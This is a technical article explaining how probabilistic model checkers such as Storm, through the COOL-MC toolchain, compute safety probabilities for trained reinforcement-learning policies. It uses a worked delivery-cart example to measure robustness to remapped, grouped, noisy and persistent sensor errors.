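# Measuring the robustness and feature reliance of trained policies with probabilistic model checking

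## How a model checker computes the safety probability of a trained policy

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to do a particular thing, given a mathematical model that includes the system's random behaviour. The user provides the model and a property, which is a statement about how a run of the system unfolds, such as "the tank eventually runs dry". A program called a model checker then returns the probability of that property. According to the manual of PRISM, one of the standard model checkers, the program computes the probability by exhaustive search and numerical solution, so it does not have to simulate many runs and count.

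In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, collects rewards, and gradually learns a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action based on the current observation. High reward does not guarantee safe behaviour. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) point out in *COOL-MC* that rewards generally cannot express complex safety requirements, and that it is hard to tell during training whether the policy has trained long enough. Placing the trained policy inside a probabilistic model of its environment makes it possible to calculate the probability of unsafe behaviour, such as a 7% chance of running out of fuel before the work is done.

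*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates some of the earliest work on the method to the 1980s, when the main aim was to show that randomised algorithms were correct. *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability* (Hansson and Jonsson, 1994) presented a logic for statements such as "there is at least a 98% chance of service within 2 seconds of a request", and properties are still usually written in logics descended from it. Applications have since spread from network protocols to robots, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a growing overlap with planning and reinforcement learning, which often use the same models. They count PRISM and Storm among the mature general-purpose tools. Storm, described in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020), has been open source since 2017 and is still under active development,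 with version 1.13.0 released on 16 May 2026.

COOL-MC, which Gross and colleagues presented in 2022, joins the two fields. It is a Python toolchain built on Storm and OpenAI Gym, a widely used library of training environments. It can train a policy, and it can also query a trained policy while building the model, then pass that model to Storm. A similar tool, MoGym, appeared at about the same time. According to Gross and colleagues, the main difference is that COOL-MC can also alter the policy's input.

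### The environment as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions Act, and a transition function Tr. The number Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and for each state and action these probabilities add up to 1. The MDP does not specify which action to take, only the probability of each next state once an action is chosen. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects future transitions.

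Each state is a vector of features (f₁, …, f_d), for example a position, a fuel level and a count of finished jobs. Labels mark the states that a property refers to, such as unsafe states.

The delivery cart example is small enough to solve by hand. A cart has two jobs to do and starts with a full tank of 3 units of fuel. Its features are the fuel level, from 0 to 3, and the number of finished jobs. Each job uses 1 unit of fuel with probability 0.7, 2 units with probability 0.2 and 3 units with probability 0.1. If a job needs more fuel than the tank holds, the cart is stranded on the road. Each job ends at a pump, so a cart that arrives with an empty tank can still refuel, and refuelling always fills the tank. The run ends when the cart has finished both jobs or is stranded.

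Storm accepts models in the PRISM language, where a model is a set of variables plus commands. A command has an action name in square brackets, a condition under which the action is available, and the possible updates with their probabilities. A prime marks the new value of a variable. The cart looks like this:

```
mdp

module cart
  fuel  : [0..3] init 3;
  jobs  : [0..2] init 0;
  stuck : bool init false;

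  [drive]  fuel=3 & jobs<2 -> 0.7:(fuel'=2)&(jobs'=jobs+1)
                            + 0.2:(fuel'=1)&(jobs'=jobs+1)
                            + 0.1:(fuel'=0)&(jobs'=jobs+1);
  [drive]  fuel=2 & jobs<2 -> 0.7:(fuel'=1)&(jobs'=jobs+1)
                            + 0.2:(fuel'=0)&(jobs'=jobs+1)
                            + 0.1:(fuel'=0)&(stuck'=true);
  [drive]  fuel=1 & jobs<2 -> 0.7:(fuel'=0)&(jobs'=jobs+1)
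                            + 0.3:(fuel'=0)&(stuck'=true);
  [drive]  fuel=0 & jobs<2 & !stuck -> (stuck'=true);
  [refuel] jobs<2 & !stuck -> (fuel'=3);
endmodule

label "stranded" = stuck;
label "done" = jobs=2;
```

The variable `stuck` is bookkeeping for the model, and the policy does not receive it. Both actions are available throughout the run. COOL-MC's documentation recommends keeping all actions available because a learning agent may otherwise choose one that does not exist in its current state.

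### The policy and its observation

A memoryless deterministic policy π always maps the same observation to the same action. An observation function 𝕆 turns the state s into the vector 𝕆(s) that the policy receives.

The function 𝕆 can simply convert states into the input format a policy expects. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model of intensive-care treatment derived from about 17,000 patient records. The model identifies its states by integers, but the policy expects 47 clinical features, so 𝕆 supplies the matching feature vector whenever the tool queries the policy. The definition also allows the observed features to differ from the true ones.

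In the unmodified cart, 𝕆 changes nothing, so the gauge shows the true fuel level. The policy drives when the reading is at least 2 and refuels otherwise. A learning algorithm could plausibly learn this rule, since a job uses 1.4 units on average and 2 units are enough for 90% of jobs.

### Building the induced Markov chain

Once a policy has fixed the action in every state it can reach, no choice remains. The model that is left is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which every state has exactly one probability distribution over next states. Its transition function is

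Tr^π(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(𝕆(s)), s′).

The state s occurs twice on the right-hand side. The policy chooses an action based only on the observation 𝕆(s), but the effect of that action depends on the true state s. For example, a cart with a broken fuel gauge chooses its action from the false reading, but the action uses up its actual fuel.

COOL-MC builds this chain on the fly, without writing out the whole MDP first. Gross gives the procedure as a depth-first traversal that starts at s₀:

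1. If the chain already contains the state, or the state no longer matters for the property, go back. Otherwise add it to the chain and attach its labels.
2. Compute the observation 𝕆(s) and query the policy for an action.
3. Copy into the chain every successor that has a positive probability under that action, together with the probability. Ignore the successors of all other actions.
4. Repeat from step 1 for each of these successors.

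When the traversal finds no new states, Storm receives the complete chain and the property. For the cart, the traversal produces the following chain, where "done" stands for any state with both jobs finished.

| True state (fuel, jobs finished) | Action | Next states | Probability of ending stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | drive | (2, 1) with 0.7; (1, 1) with 0.2; (0, 1) with 0.1 | 0.07 |
| (2, 1) | drive | done with 0.9; stranded with 0.1 | 0.1 |
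| (1, 1) | refuel | (3, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | refuel | (3, 1) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | drive | done | 0 |

The last column comes from a simple rule. Let x(s) be the probability of eventually ending up stranded from state s. Then x is 1 in the stranded state and 0 in a done state, and everywhere else it is the average of the successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. For the initial state this gives

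x(3, 0) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.07.

P(F stranded), the probability that the cart is eventually stranded, is 0.07. Every run of this policy ends either stranded or done, so P(F done) is 0.93. All of the risk comes from the decision to drive the second job on 2 units of fuel.

The cart's chain has no loops, so the checker can compute the probability in one pass backwards from the end. In larger chains with loops, the values depend on each other. The checker can then solve a system of linear equations or use value iteration, which repeats the averaging step until the values barely change. Value iteration gives approximations and can stop too early, so Hensel and colleagues included techniques to prevent this and an option for exact rational arithmetic. Papers in this area tend to call their results exact, which in practice means free of sampling error. Some numerical error is still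 possible unless the user picks the exact option. Simulation is still much less precise. An estimate of 0.07 from 1,000 simulated runs of the cart would have a standard error of about 0.008, which could easily hide a small change in risk.

How much the on-the-fly construction saves depends on the policy. In a taxi environment that Gross and colleagues used, which is similar to the cart but larger, with passengers and a fuel tank, the full MDP has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, while the chain of one trained policy has 252 states and 507 transitions. In the sepsis model, Gross found that the trained policy can reach all 717 states, so only the number of transitions falls, from 112,821 to 35,045. The cart is like the sepsis model, with seven states in both the full MDP and the chain. Even with on-the-fly construction, sufficiently large models exhaust the available memory or time.

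The procedure queries the network without analysing its internals, so it works for a network of any size. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, contrast this with methods that translate the network into an optimisation problem and scale badly with the number of layers and neurons. But the procedure requires discrete states and actions, and the policy must choose actions based only on the current observation. If a policy uses its history, the modeller has to add that history to the state, which makes the model bigger.

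Many training algorithms produce a stochastic policy, one that draws its action at random from a distribution π(a | s). The chain then needs the weighted sum over actions:

Tr^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′).

If the cart's policy chose between driving and refuelling with equal probability at a reading of 2, the risk in state (2, 1) would fall to 0.05 and the total to 0.035. A common shortcut is to keep only the most probable action in each state, but this describes a different policy. Gross and Spieker compared this shortcut with using the full action distribution on small versions of Atari games. For Freeway, both methods gave a 0.7 probability of crossing the road. For Crazy Climber, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0.0 and the full distribution gave 1.0. This is probably because their property set no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move, repeated for long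 enough, makes a collision almost certain.

### Writing the property

The usual language for these properties is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, which goes back to Hansson and Jonsson. It wraps a statement about a single run in an operator P for its probability. Its basic parts, as defined in PRISM's *The P operator*, take only a few lines:

- F x ("eventually") holds for a run if x becomes true at some point. Many papers write ◇x for the same thing.
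- x U y ("until") holds if y becomes true at some point and x is true in every state before that.
- A step bound limits the time allowed. F≤k x holds if x becomes true within k transitions, and U≤k works in the same way.

The query `P=? [ F "stranded" ]` returns the probability, which is 0.07 for the cart. The version with a threshold, `P<0.1 [ F "stranded" ]`, returns true or false.

Small changes to a property can change the result considerably. P(F≤2 done) is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, because only a cart that skips the pump finishes in two steps. With three steps allowed, P(F≤3 done) is 0.93. The until property P(fuel > 0 U done) gives the probability that the cart finishes without its tank being empty at any earlier point. It equals 0.63 + 0.2 = 0.83, because it excludes the 0.1 share of runs that reach the first pump empty.

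### Pmax and Pmin, when choices remain open

The cart's probability of being stranded depends on the policy that chooses its actions. For a given property of an MDP, Pmax is the highest probability over all ways of choosing the actions, and Pmin is the lowest. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define both over all strategies, including those that remember the past or act at random. They note that memoryless deterministic strategies are sufficient for "eventually" properties like these, so adding memory or randomness cannot raise Pmax or lower Pmin.

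For the cart, Pmin(F stranded) is 0: refuel before the second job and a trip can never need more than the tank holds. The worst strategy drives every time. It reaches the second job with 2, 1 or 0 units of fuel and then gets stranded with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 1, so

Pmax(F stranded) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.23.

The policy's 0.07 lies between the Pmin of 0 and the Pmax of 0.23. Whether Pmax is the best or worst value depends on the property. In the sepsis model, Gross computed a Pmin of 0.633 and a Pmax of 0.8751 for the patient's survival, so 0.8751 is the best any treatment policy can do. The trained policy also achieved 0.8751. For the cart, a low P(F stranded) means little without P(F done), because a cart that refuels forever is never stranded but never delivers anything.

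On an induced Markov chain, Pmax and Pmin are equal because no choices remain. They can differ when the model still contains a choice, as when a permissive policy allows a set of actions in a state instead of one, or when an attacker can pick among several false readings.

### Changing what the policy sees

The computed probability depends on both the policy and the model. Gross and colleagues state that COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the environment in which a policy was trained and the MDP in which the tool checks it, so the modeller must make the two agree. The bridge-maintenance study *COOL-MC* (2026) likewise limits its formal guarantees to the modelled MDP, but argues that the odd behaviour such a check uncovers is a property of the policy itself and could carry over to similar environments. That argument seems reasonable for behaviour such as ignoring one of the network's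 inputs, but it is much weaker for the safety probability, which changes with the MDP's transition probabilities.

Three things go into the induced chain: the environment Tr, the policy π and the observation function 𝕆. To measure robustness, or reliance on an input, one can hold the first two fixed and replace only the third. With a changed observation function 𝕆′, the chain becomes

Tr(s, π(𝕆′(s)), s′).

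The COOL-MC documentation describes one use of this, checking a policy on less precise features "without changing the environment". Only the reading changes, while the tank still empties at the same rate and the network keeps its weights. Such errors are fairly common in practice. The platelet-inventory study *COOL-MC* (2026) suggests checking whether a blood bank's ordering policy can cope with stock figures that are slightly off because of manual counting or late database updates.

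The tool has to rebuild the chain from the initial state each time, because one changed action can lead to states that the first chain did not contain. Storm then computes the same property on the new chain, and the difference between the two probabilities is the effect of the changed reading.

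## Choosing the property, the permitted changes and the reference values

The same policy can look robust or fragile depending on choices made before measurement: which property to compute, what kind of error the readings may contain, how large that error may be, and what to compare the result with.

### The property

A reward total adds up all the rewards in a run, so quite different failures can produce the same number. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, trained a taxi that is penalized at nearly every step. The penalty is 21 plus the distance to the passenger while the taxi is empty, or to the destination while the passenger is on board. The taxi therefore receives the same penalty of 24 per step whether it idles three cells from a waiting passenger or three cells from the destination with the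 passenger on board.

Two plain queries separate these cases. They use one label for the states in which the taxi has picked up its first passenger and another for those in which it has delivered that passenger. The probability that the taxi never picks the passenger up is 1 − P(F picked up). The probability that it picks the passenger up but never delivers them is P(F picked up) − P(F delivered), since every delivery needs a pick-up first.

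Gross and colleagues used more specific properties. In one, the taxi keeps at least 4 units of fuel until it reaches a point after which it drives around forever with one job done and a passenger on board. Another is the same except that no passenger is on board. One of their attacks raised the probability of the first from 0 to 0.19 but left the second at 0. Both formulas put the operator G ("always") directly inside an "until". PCTL requires a separate P for every temporal operator, so these are strictly formulas of linear temporal logic.

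The reward in the platelet study *COOL-MC* has a similar problem because it combines shortages and expired units, weighted 5 to 1, in one number. The best average reward in training was −47.13. The model checker computes separate probabilities for the blood bank running out of platelets (2.9%) and filling its store completely (1.1%) within 200 steps. An until property shows that the stock drops from at least 5 units straight to zero in 1.5% of runs, so the staff get no warning of about half of all stockouts.

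Whether a property needs a step bound depends mostly on whether runs end. The cart's run normally ends with the second job or on the road, so P(F stranded) is the risk of one outing. The platelet model cycles through the week forever. If a stockout remains possible from every state the policy can reach, its unbounded probability is 1. Most changed readings would leave it at 1, so the comparison would show no difference. The study uses a bound of 200 steps, which is 100 days, because the model takes one step for the order and one for the day's demand. Between 150 and 400 steps, the stockout probability grew by about 11% on average with every 25 extra steps. The bound should therefore come from the application, for example the time between two manual stock counts, and it has to be the same before and after the change.

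A safety property needs a second property that measures task completion, because a policy can stay safe without ever finishing its task. For example, if the cart's gauge reads two units too low, a full tank reads 1, so the cart refuels forever and P(F stranded) and P(F done) both drop to 0. Whenever these two probabilities add up to less than 1, some runs reach neither outcome. The 2022 tool paper, *COOL-MC*, plots both kinds of probability for its taxi, running out of fuel and finishing two jobs. The platelet model has no final task, so the natural second property there is the opposite failure, a full store, since a policy can avoid stockouts just by ordering too much.

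### What kind of error the readings may contain

Suppose the fuel gauge shows one unit too much, except that a full tank still reads 3. When the cart has 1 unit left before the second job, the gauge now shows 2, so the cart drives instead of refuelling. It reaches that state with probability 0.2 and then gets stranded with probability 0.3, which adds 0.06 to the original 0.07.

If the gauge always makes this error, the reading is a fixed function of the true fuel level. The policy still takes exactly one action in each state, so there is one Markov chain and one probability, 0.13. To justify this calculation, an analyst must know the function, for example from a calibration table or the rounding rule of a cheaper sensor.

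Now suppose the gauge makes the error half of the time, at random. Write O(o | s) for the probability of reading o in state s. The chain's transition function becomes

Tr′(s, s′) = Σₒ O(o | s) · Tr(s, π(o), s′).

This weighted sum gives a single chain, as it does for a stochastic policy, and the cart's risk is 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.10. But the analyst also needs to know how often each wrong reading occurs in each state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a yes/no sensor by its sensitivity, the probability of a detection when the thing is there, and its specificity, the probability of no detection when it is not. The paper also assumes that each proposition depends only on its own sensor. If one loose cable disturbs two sensors at once, multiplying their separate error rates gives the wrong answer.

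The formula also draws a new error at every step, but many real faults persist. An error with a 1% chance of occurring at each step occurs at least once in about 87% of 200-step runs, whereas a fault with a 1% chance of being present from the start affects 1% of runs. To model a persistent fault, the modeller can add a hidden variable to the state, like `stuck` in the cart's model.

Sometimes the analyst knows only that the gauge may read one unit high, not when or how often. Each state then has a set of possible readings, and the actions the policy chooses for them form a permissive policy. The model remains an MDP, so the checker returns both a minimum and a maximum probability, here a Pmin of 0.07 and a Pmax of 0.13. This calculation requires the least knowledge, only a limit on the errors. But Pmax is the probability if every error comes at the worst moment, as if an opponent who knew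 the true fuel level had picked it. It is therefore a guaranteed upper bound if the limit is correct, but a rather poor forecast of how an old gauge will behave.

An analyst can model an imprecise sensor either way. The 2022 *COOL-MC* can give the policy a reading of 6 for every fuel level from 6 to 10, which produces one probability. It can also group levels 8, 9 and 10 and allow every action that the policy would take at any of them, which produces an interval. The first option is better if the analyst knows which number the sensor will display.

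An opponent could also change the error over time. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) study policies that have a memory and receive only noisy observations. They distinguish errors that depend only on the current state and action from errors that may also depend on the history. In their example, a rover measures the texture and grain size of sand before it crosses. A bias towards "smooth" readings misleads it at one point of its plan but helps it at another, so an error that can switch does more damage than one that stays the same. Allowing history-dependent errors therefore gives the more cautious result. For a memoryless policy and an "eventually" property, both types of error should give the same result, because memory cannot raise Pmax. With a step bound, an opponent may gain by counting the remaining steps.

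### How large the change may be

In the taxi study, Gross and colleagues limit an attack with a perturbation bound ε, the most that any observed feature may differ from its true value. All their features are integers, so ε is an integer too. When ε = 1, attacking one feature gives at most three possible observations to check in each state, while attacking ten features at once gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Their robustness check varies one feature at a time, which keeps the number small.

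Real-valued features are harder to handle because infinitely many readings lie within ε of the true one. An analyst can try a grid of values, but the network may switch to another action between two grid points. Because the grid can miss that action, the resulting interval may be too narrow and is not a guaranteed bound.

The same ε also changes some features much more than others. The taxi's fuel level runs up to 10, its job count up to 2, and a yes/no feature records whether a passenger is on board. An ε of 1 moves the fuel level by a tenth of the tank and the job count by half its range, and it reverses the passenger feature. If the policy then appears more sensitive to the passenger feature than to fuel, the choice of ε may be the only reason. The problem is worse in the sepsis model that Gross checked, whose 47 features include age, blood values and drug doses. One unit of age is a year,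 while a one-unit change in blood pH would be fatal. It makes more sense to give each feature its own bound, based on the accuracy of the instrument that measures it. A fallback is to set each bound to the same share of the feature's range, which at least treats the features alike.

Kraske and colleagues point out that designers often lack precise error intervals. Their method instead takes an acceptable loss of performance and computes the largest deviation the policy can tolerate. The worst case never improves as the permitted deviation grows, so binary search finds this limit. For the cart, suppose a risk of up to 0.15 is acceptable. The worst-case risk is 0.13 if the gauge can be off by one unit in either direction and 0.23 if it can be off by two, so the policy tolerates an error of one unit.

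Unlike ε, the deviation that Kraske and colleagues measure limits the change in the probability of each observation, whatever the size of the misreading. They also exclude observations that have probability zero in the original model, so for a gauge modelled as perfect there would be nothing to vary unless the analyst first gave the false readings a small probability.

The analyst must also decide whether a false reading has to describe a possible state. Gross and colleagues define an attack as a function from states to states, but adding ε to a feature can produce a fuel level of 11 in a tank that holds 10. Clipping values to the feature's range prevents this, but can still allow impossible combinations of values. For example, the cart never has 2 units of fuel with no jobs finished, because it uses fuel only by driving, and after the first drive it has either finished a job or is stranded.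 Yet a gauge that reads one unit low shows this combination at the start.

A broken sensor can report impossible states, so there is no reason to exclude such readings when modelling one. Excluding them makes more sense when modelling an attacker who wants to avoid detection. The choice can make a real difference to the result, because a neural network may well react strangely to combinations that never came up in training.

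A false reading can also lead the policy to choose an action that is unavailable in the true state. Although the general definitions in *COOL-MC* assume that every action is always available, the blood bank in its platelet model cannot order at weekends, and on weekdays it can order only as much as fits in the store. A policy that mistakes Saturday for Friday might try to order ten units, an action for which the model has no transition.

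In their worst-case check, Gross and colleagues keep only the actions available in the true state. At least one action remains if the policy's normal action is available, because the possible readings always include the correct one. With a fixed or random error, this filter may leave no action, so the modeller needs a rule. The rule could treat an impossible order as no order, or the model could allow every action in every state and describe what physically happens. COOL-MC has a setting that penalises unavailable actions, but a penalty does not specify the next state for the model checker.

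### The reference values

The unperturbed probability is the obvious first reference value. For the cart it is 0.07, and the gauge that always reads one unit high raises it by 0.06. Whether that is a large increase depends on how much the cart's actions can influence the outcome.

Pmin and Pmax are the minimum and maximum probabilities of the property over all policies for the MDP. False readings cannot move a policy's probability outside this range, because whatever the policy does in response to them, some policy for the MDP does the same. If the unperturbed probability is p, it can rise by at most Pmax − p and fall by at most p − Pmin.

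The cart's P(F stranded) can range from 0 to 0.23, so a shift of 0.06 covers about a quarter of the range. The policy starts at 0.07, so the risk can rise by at most 0.16, and the shift is 37.5% of that. Errors in the fuel gauge alone can produce both extremes. If the gauge is stuck at 3, the cart always drives and the risk is 0.23. If it reads one unit low, the cart refuels before every risky trip and the risk is 0.

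If the range is narrow, we can learn little about the policy from a small shift. With a Pmin of 0.30 and a Pmax of 0.31, no misreading could move the result by more than 0.01, however badly the policy reacted to it. How far the result can move also depends on where the policy starts in the range. The trained sepsis policy already achieves the highest possible survival probability, so false readings cannot raise it.

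A wide range can mislead in the other direction, by making a serious change look small. For a platelet stockout within 200 steps, the study gives a minimum probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The maximum must be 1, because a blood bank that never orders anything is empty once its last units expire, after about five days. If a fault doubled the trained policy's stockout probability of 2.9%, the increase would cover only 3% of this range. Pmax comes from an absurd policy here, so the absolute change and the distance from the minimum are more informative. The tiny minimum also shows that nearly all of the 2.9% is due to the policy's orders, since better ordering could prevent almost all stockouts under the same demand.

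Some models are too large for this comparison. In one collision-avoidance task in the 2022 *COOL-MC* paper, the full MDP has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain of a trained policy, with 29 million transitions, still fitted. The analyst then has the unperturbed probability but not Pmin or Pmax. A substitute that takes less computation is to check a few crude policies, such as one that always takes the same action. Pmax is at least the highest probability found, and Pmin is at most the lowest.

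## Measuring the effect of remapped, coarse and noisy readings

Sensors can produce wrong readings even without an attacker. A calibration error shifts every value, a cheap sensor rounds its readings, and a dirty lens makes readings vary from one moment to the next. Each error changes the observation function differently.

### Replacing one value with another

To remap a feature, split the state into the feature under test, with value i, and all the other features, q. A function μ assigns another permitted value to each value of i. The policy in the model becomes

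τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)).

*COOL-MC* (2022) introduced this as "feature remapping". It needs no special algorithm, because the tool only queries the policy one state at a time. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), on policies written by language models, still describes COOL-MC's construction the same way.

In the cart, reading 1 as 2 raises the risk from 0.07 to 0.13, and reading 2 as 1 lowers it to 0. Reading a full tank as 2 changes nothing, because the policy drives at both values. All three errors are one unit in size, but only in the first two do the true and displayed values lie on different sides of the point where the policy switches from refuelling to driving. A neural network's switching points aren't known in advance, but trying one remapping after another can find them with fairly little computation.

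The 2022 paper tried this on a taxi whose tank holds 10 units of fuel, with two policies trained for 37,000 and 60,000 episodes. Gross and colleagues plotted the probability of running out of fuel on the road and the probability of finishing two jobs, in three settings:

- The taxi gets a tank of a different size, and the gauge is correct.
- The tank still holds 10 units, but the policy sees a lower maximum, such as 6.
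- The remapping stays fixed while the size of the real tank varies.

The lower maximum acts as a virtual tank, which could let a manufacturer use one policy in several vehicles. The paper gives these results only as curves and doesn't discuss them. It does report that, with true readings, the policy trained for longer never runs out of fuel and always finishes both jobs, so any change from these values in that policy's curves is a deterioration.

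A different tank also changes the environment, so the policy may not be the cause of a worse result. Suppose the cart's tank held only 2 units. Each job would then strand the cart with a probability of at least 0.1, and P(F done) would fall from 0.93 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But Pmax(F done) for the smaller tank is also 0.81, so no other policy could do better. Recomputing Pmax for every tank size shows how much of the shortfall is due to the vehicle's limits and how much to the policy. A pure remapping leaves the environment unchanged, so Pmax does not need to be recomputed.

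### Grouping values that the sensor cannot tell apart

Some sensors cannot distinguish neighbouring values, and the analyst may not know which number the policy will receive. *COOL-MC* handles this by dividing the feature's values into groups. If K is the group that contains the true value i, the tool builds the permissive policy

τ(q, i) = { π(q, k) : k in K }.

The method queries the network once for every value in the group, keeps the other features fixed, and allows every action the network returns. If all the values lead to the same action, the policy's behavior in that state doesn't change. Otherwise the model leaves the choice between the actions open, and the result is an interval from Pmin to Pmax.

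Suppose the cart's gauge cannot tell 1 unit from 2. The policy refuels at 1 and drives at 2, so both actions are allowed at both levels. Always refuelling there gives a risk of 0 and always driving gives 0.13, so the risk lies between these two values. Other groupings give quite different results:

| Fuel levels in one group | P(F stranded) | P(F done) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
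| 2 and 3 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.87 to 1 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 0 to 0.23 | 0.77 to 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 to 0.13 | 0 to 1 |

A gauge that merges 2 and 3 loses information that this policy never uses. In the last row, the cart may also refuel with a full tank, and it can do so forever, so it may never finish its jobs. Its risk of being stranded still looks no worse than when the gauge merges 1 and 2.

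The interval always contains the result for true readings, since the true value belongs to its own group. It also contains the result of every remapping that stays within the groups, and of every random mixture of such readings. It can be wider than the range these results span, because the checker chooses a reading separately in each state. With more jobs to do, it could treat 2 units as a 1 before one job and as a 2 before the next, which a real gauge that always displays the same number for a group cannot do.

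Gross and colleagues grouped the taxi's highest fuel levels, from a starting level up to 10, and report that the interval between the minimum and maximum narrows as the starting level rises. The interval cannot widen in this direction, because a higher starting level puts fewer values in the group, and the larger group allows every action that the smaller one does. It is more useful to look for points where the interval suddenly widens as the group grows, because there the added fuel level has brought in an action that affects the property.

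### Random noise

With a noisy sensor, the chain adds up, over all readings o, the probability O(o | s) of that reading multiplied by the probability that the policy's response to it leads to s′:

Tr′(s, s′) = Σₒ O(o | s) · Tr(s, π(o), s′).

Many readings lead to the same action. Let π′(a | s) be the total probability of all the readings at which the policy picks action a. The sum then becomes

Tr′(s, s′) = Σₐ π′(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′),

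which is the formula that Gross and Spieker use for stochastic policies. The network itself is still deterministic, because it always gives the same action for the same reading. But from the same true state it now takes different actions with fixed probabilities. Noise therefore turns a deterministic policy into a stochastic one on the true states, and a tool that can check stochastic policies can check noisy sensors too. The noise can even be inside the policy. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) models policies that run on error-prone quantum circuits as stochastic policies, and checks the resulting chain with Storm.

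Suppose the cart's gauge is wrong with probability q, and is then equally likely to show one unit too many or one too few. Readings above 3 count as 3, and readings below 0 count as 0. Only two states matter:

- With 2 units left before the second job, the gauge shows 1 with probability q/2 and the cart refuels. Its risk in this state falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × (1 − q/2).
- With 1 unit left, the gauge shows 2 with probability q/2 and the cart drives. Its risk in this state rises from 0 to 0.3 × q/2.

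The cart reaches the first state with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2, so

P(F stranded) = 0.07 × (1 − q/2) + 0.06 × q/2 = 0.07 − 0.005q.

The noise makes the cart slightly safer. Even a gauge that is never right (q = 1) gives a risk of 0.065. Reading too low prevents a gamble that the policy takes often, while reading too high causes a worse gamble that comes up less often. But the noise also lowers the probability of finishing both jobs without a stop at the pump, P(F≤2 done), from 0.63 to 0.385 when q = 1.

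This also shows why a small change in the probability is weak evidence that the policy ignores a feature. At q = 1 the cart takes the wrong action half the time in both states, and the two effects almost cancel. It is therefore sensible to compare the action probabilities in each state as well as the final result.

### Errors that persist from one step to the next

The noise formula fails when an error persists. A gauge that reads too high now because its needle is bent will also read too high at the next pump. The next reading therefore depends on the needle, but the state records only the true fuel level and the job count. The model no longer satisfies the Markov property, so multiplying the step probabilities gives the wrong probability for a run.

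A hidden variable b for the bias repairs this. Write o(s, b) for the reading in state s under bias b, and B(b, b′) for the probability that the bias changes from b to b′ in one step. The new transition function is

Tr′((s, b), (s′, b′)) = Tr(s, π(o(s, b)), s′) · B(b, b′).

The policy still receives only the reading. For a permanent bias, b never changes after the start of the run, so the analyst can check one remapping for each possible bias and average the results, weighted by how likely each bias is. An intermittent fault needs the full construction, which can multiply the number of states by the number of possible biases.

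With two jobs, the cart's gauge can mislead the policy only once per run, so the risk is the same whether or not errors persist. It is 0.10 for a gauge that reads one unit high with probability 0.5. With three jobs, the risk depends on whether errors persist. The table shows the risk from the start and from each fuel level with two jobs left.

| Position of the cart | Gauge always right | Gauge always one unit high | New error with probability 0.5 at each step |
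|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units, two jobs left | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2 units, two jobs left | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.205 |
| 1 unit, two jobs left | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0 units, two jobs left | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Start: 3 units, three jobs left | 0.091 | 0.290 | 0.1935 |

The last row is the average of the three rows above it, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the fuel the first job uses. If errors are new at each step, the risk is 0.1935. If half of all carts have a gauge that permanently reads high, the risk is 0.5 × 0.091 + 0.5 × 0.290 = 0.1905.

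The difference of 0.003 comes from a single sequence of events. The first job leaves 1 unit, the gauge reads correctly, and the cart refuels. The second job leaves 1 unit again, but the gauge reads high and the cart gets stranded. This cannot happen with a lasting bias, because a gauge that reads correctly at the first pump also reads correctly at the second.

In this case persistence lowers the risk slightly, but it can raise the risk greatly where an accident requires several errors in a row. Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if its camera misses it in ten consecutive frames, and the probability of a miss is 0.1 per frame. The car then hits the obstacle in one of ten billion approaches if the errors are independent, but in one of ten if glare causes all ten misses at once. The average risk also doesn't show the differences between carts. Among those with a lasting bias, half have a risk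 of 0.091 and the other half 0.290, so the operator would benefit from finding and repairing the bad gauges.

### Faults in carrying out the action

Errors can also arise after the policy has chosen its action. Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives noisy sensors and hardware faults as reasons to check policies probabilistically, but its method, MOSAIC, models only the faults. For each action the policy chooses, a fault model lists the sequences of actions the hardware may carry out and the probability of each. For example, the action might fail to happen, or it might "stick" and happen twice.

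The cart example shows why such a fault is no substitute for sensor noise. If the hardware sometimes ignores a command, the cart stays where it is, the policy repeats the command, and the risk of being stranded remains 0.07. If a command sticks with probability 0.2, the cart may set off on its second job without checking the gauge. A cart that never checks its gauge has a risk of 0.23, the same as the worst strategy, so the overall risk becomes 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.102. Both results depend on the fault and on how the policy responds to true readings, not on how it would respond to false ones.

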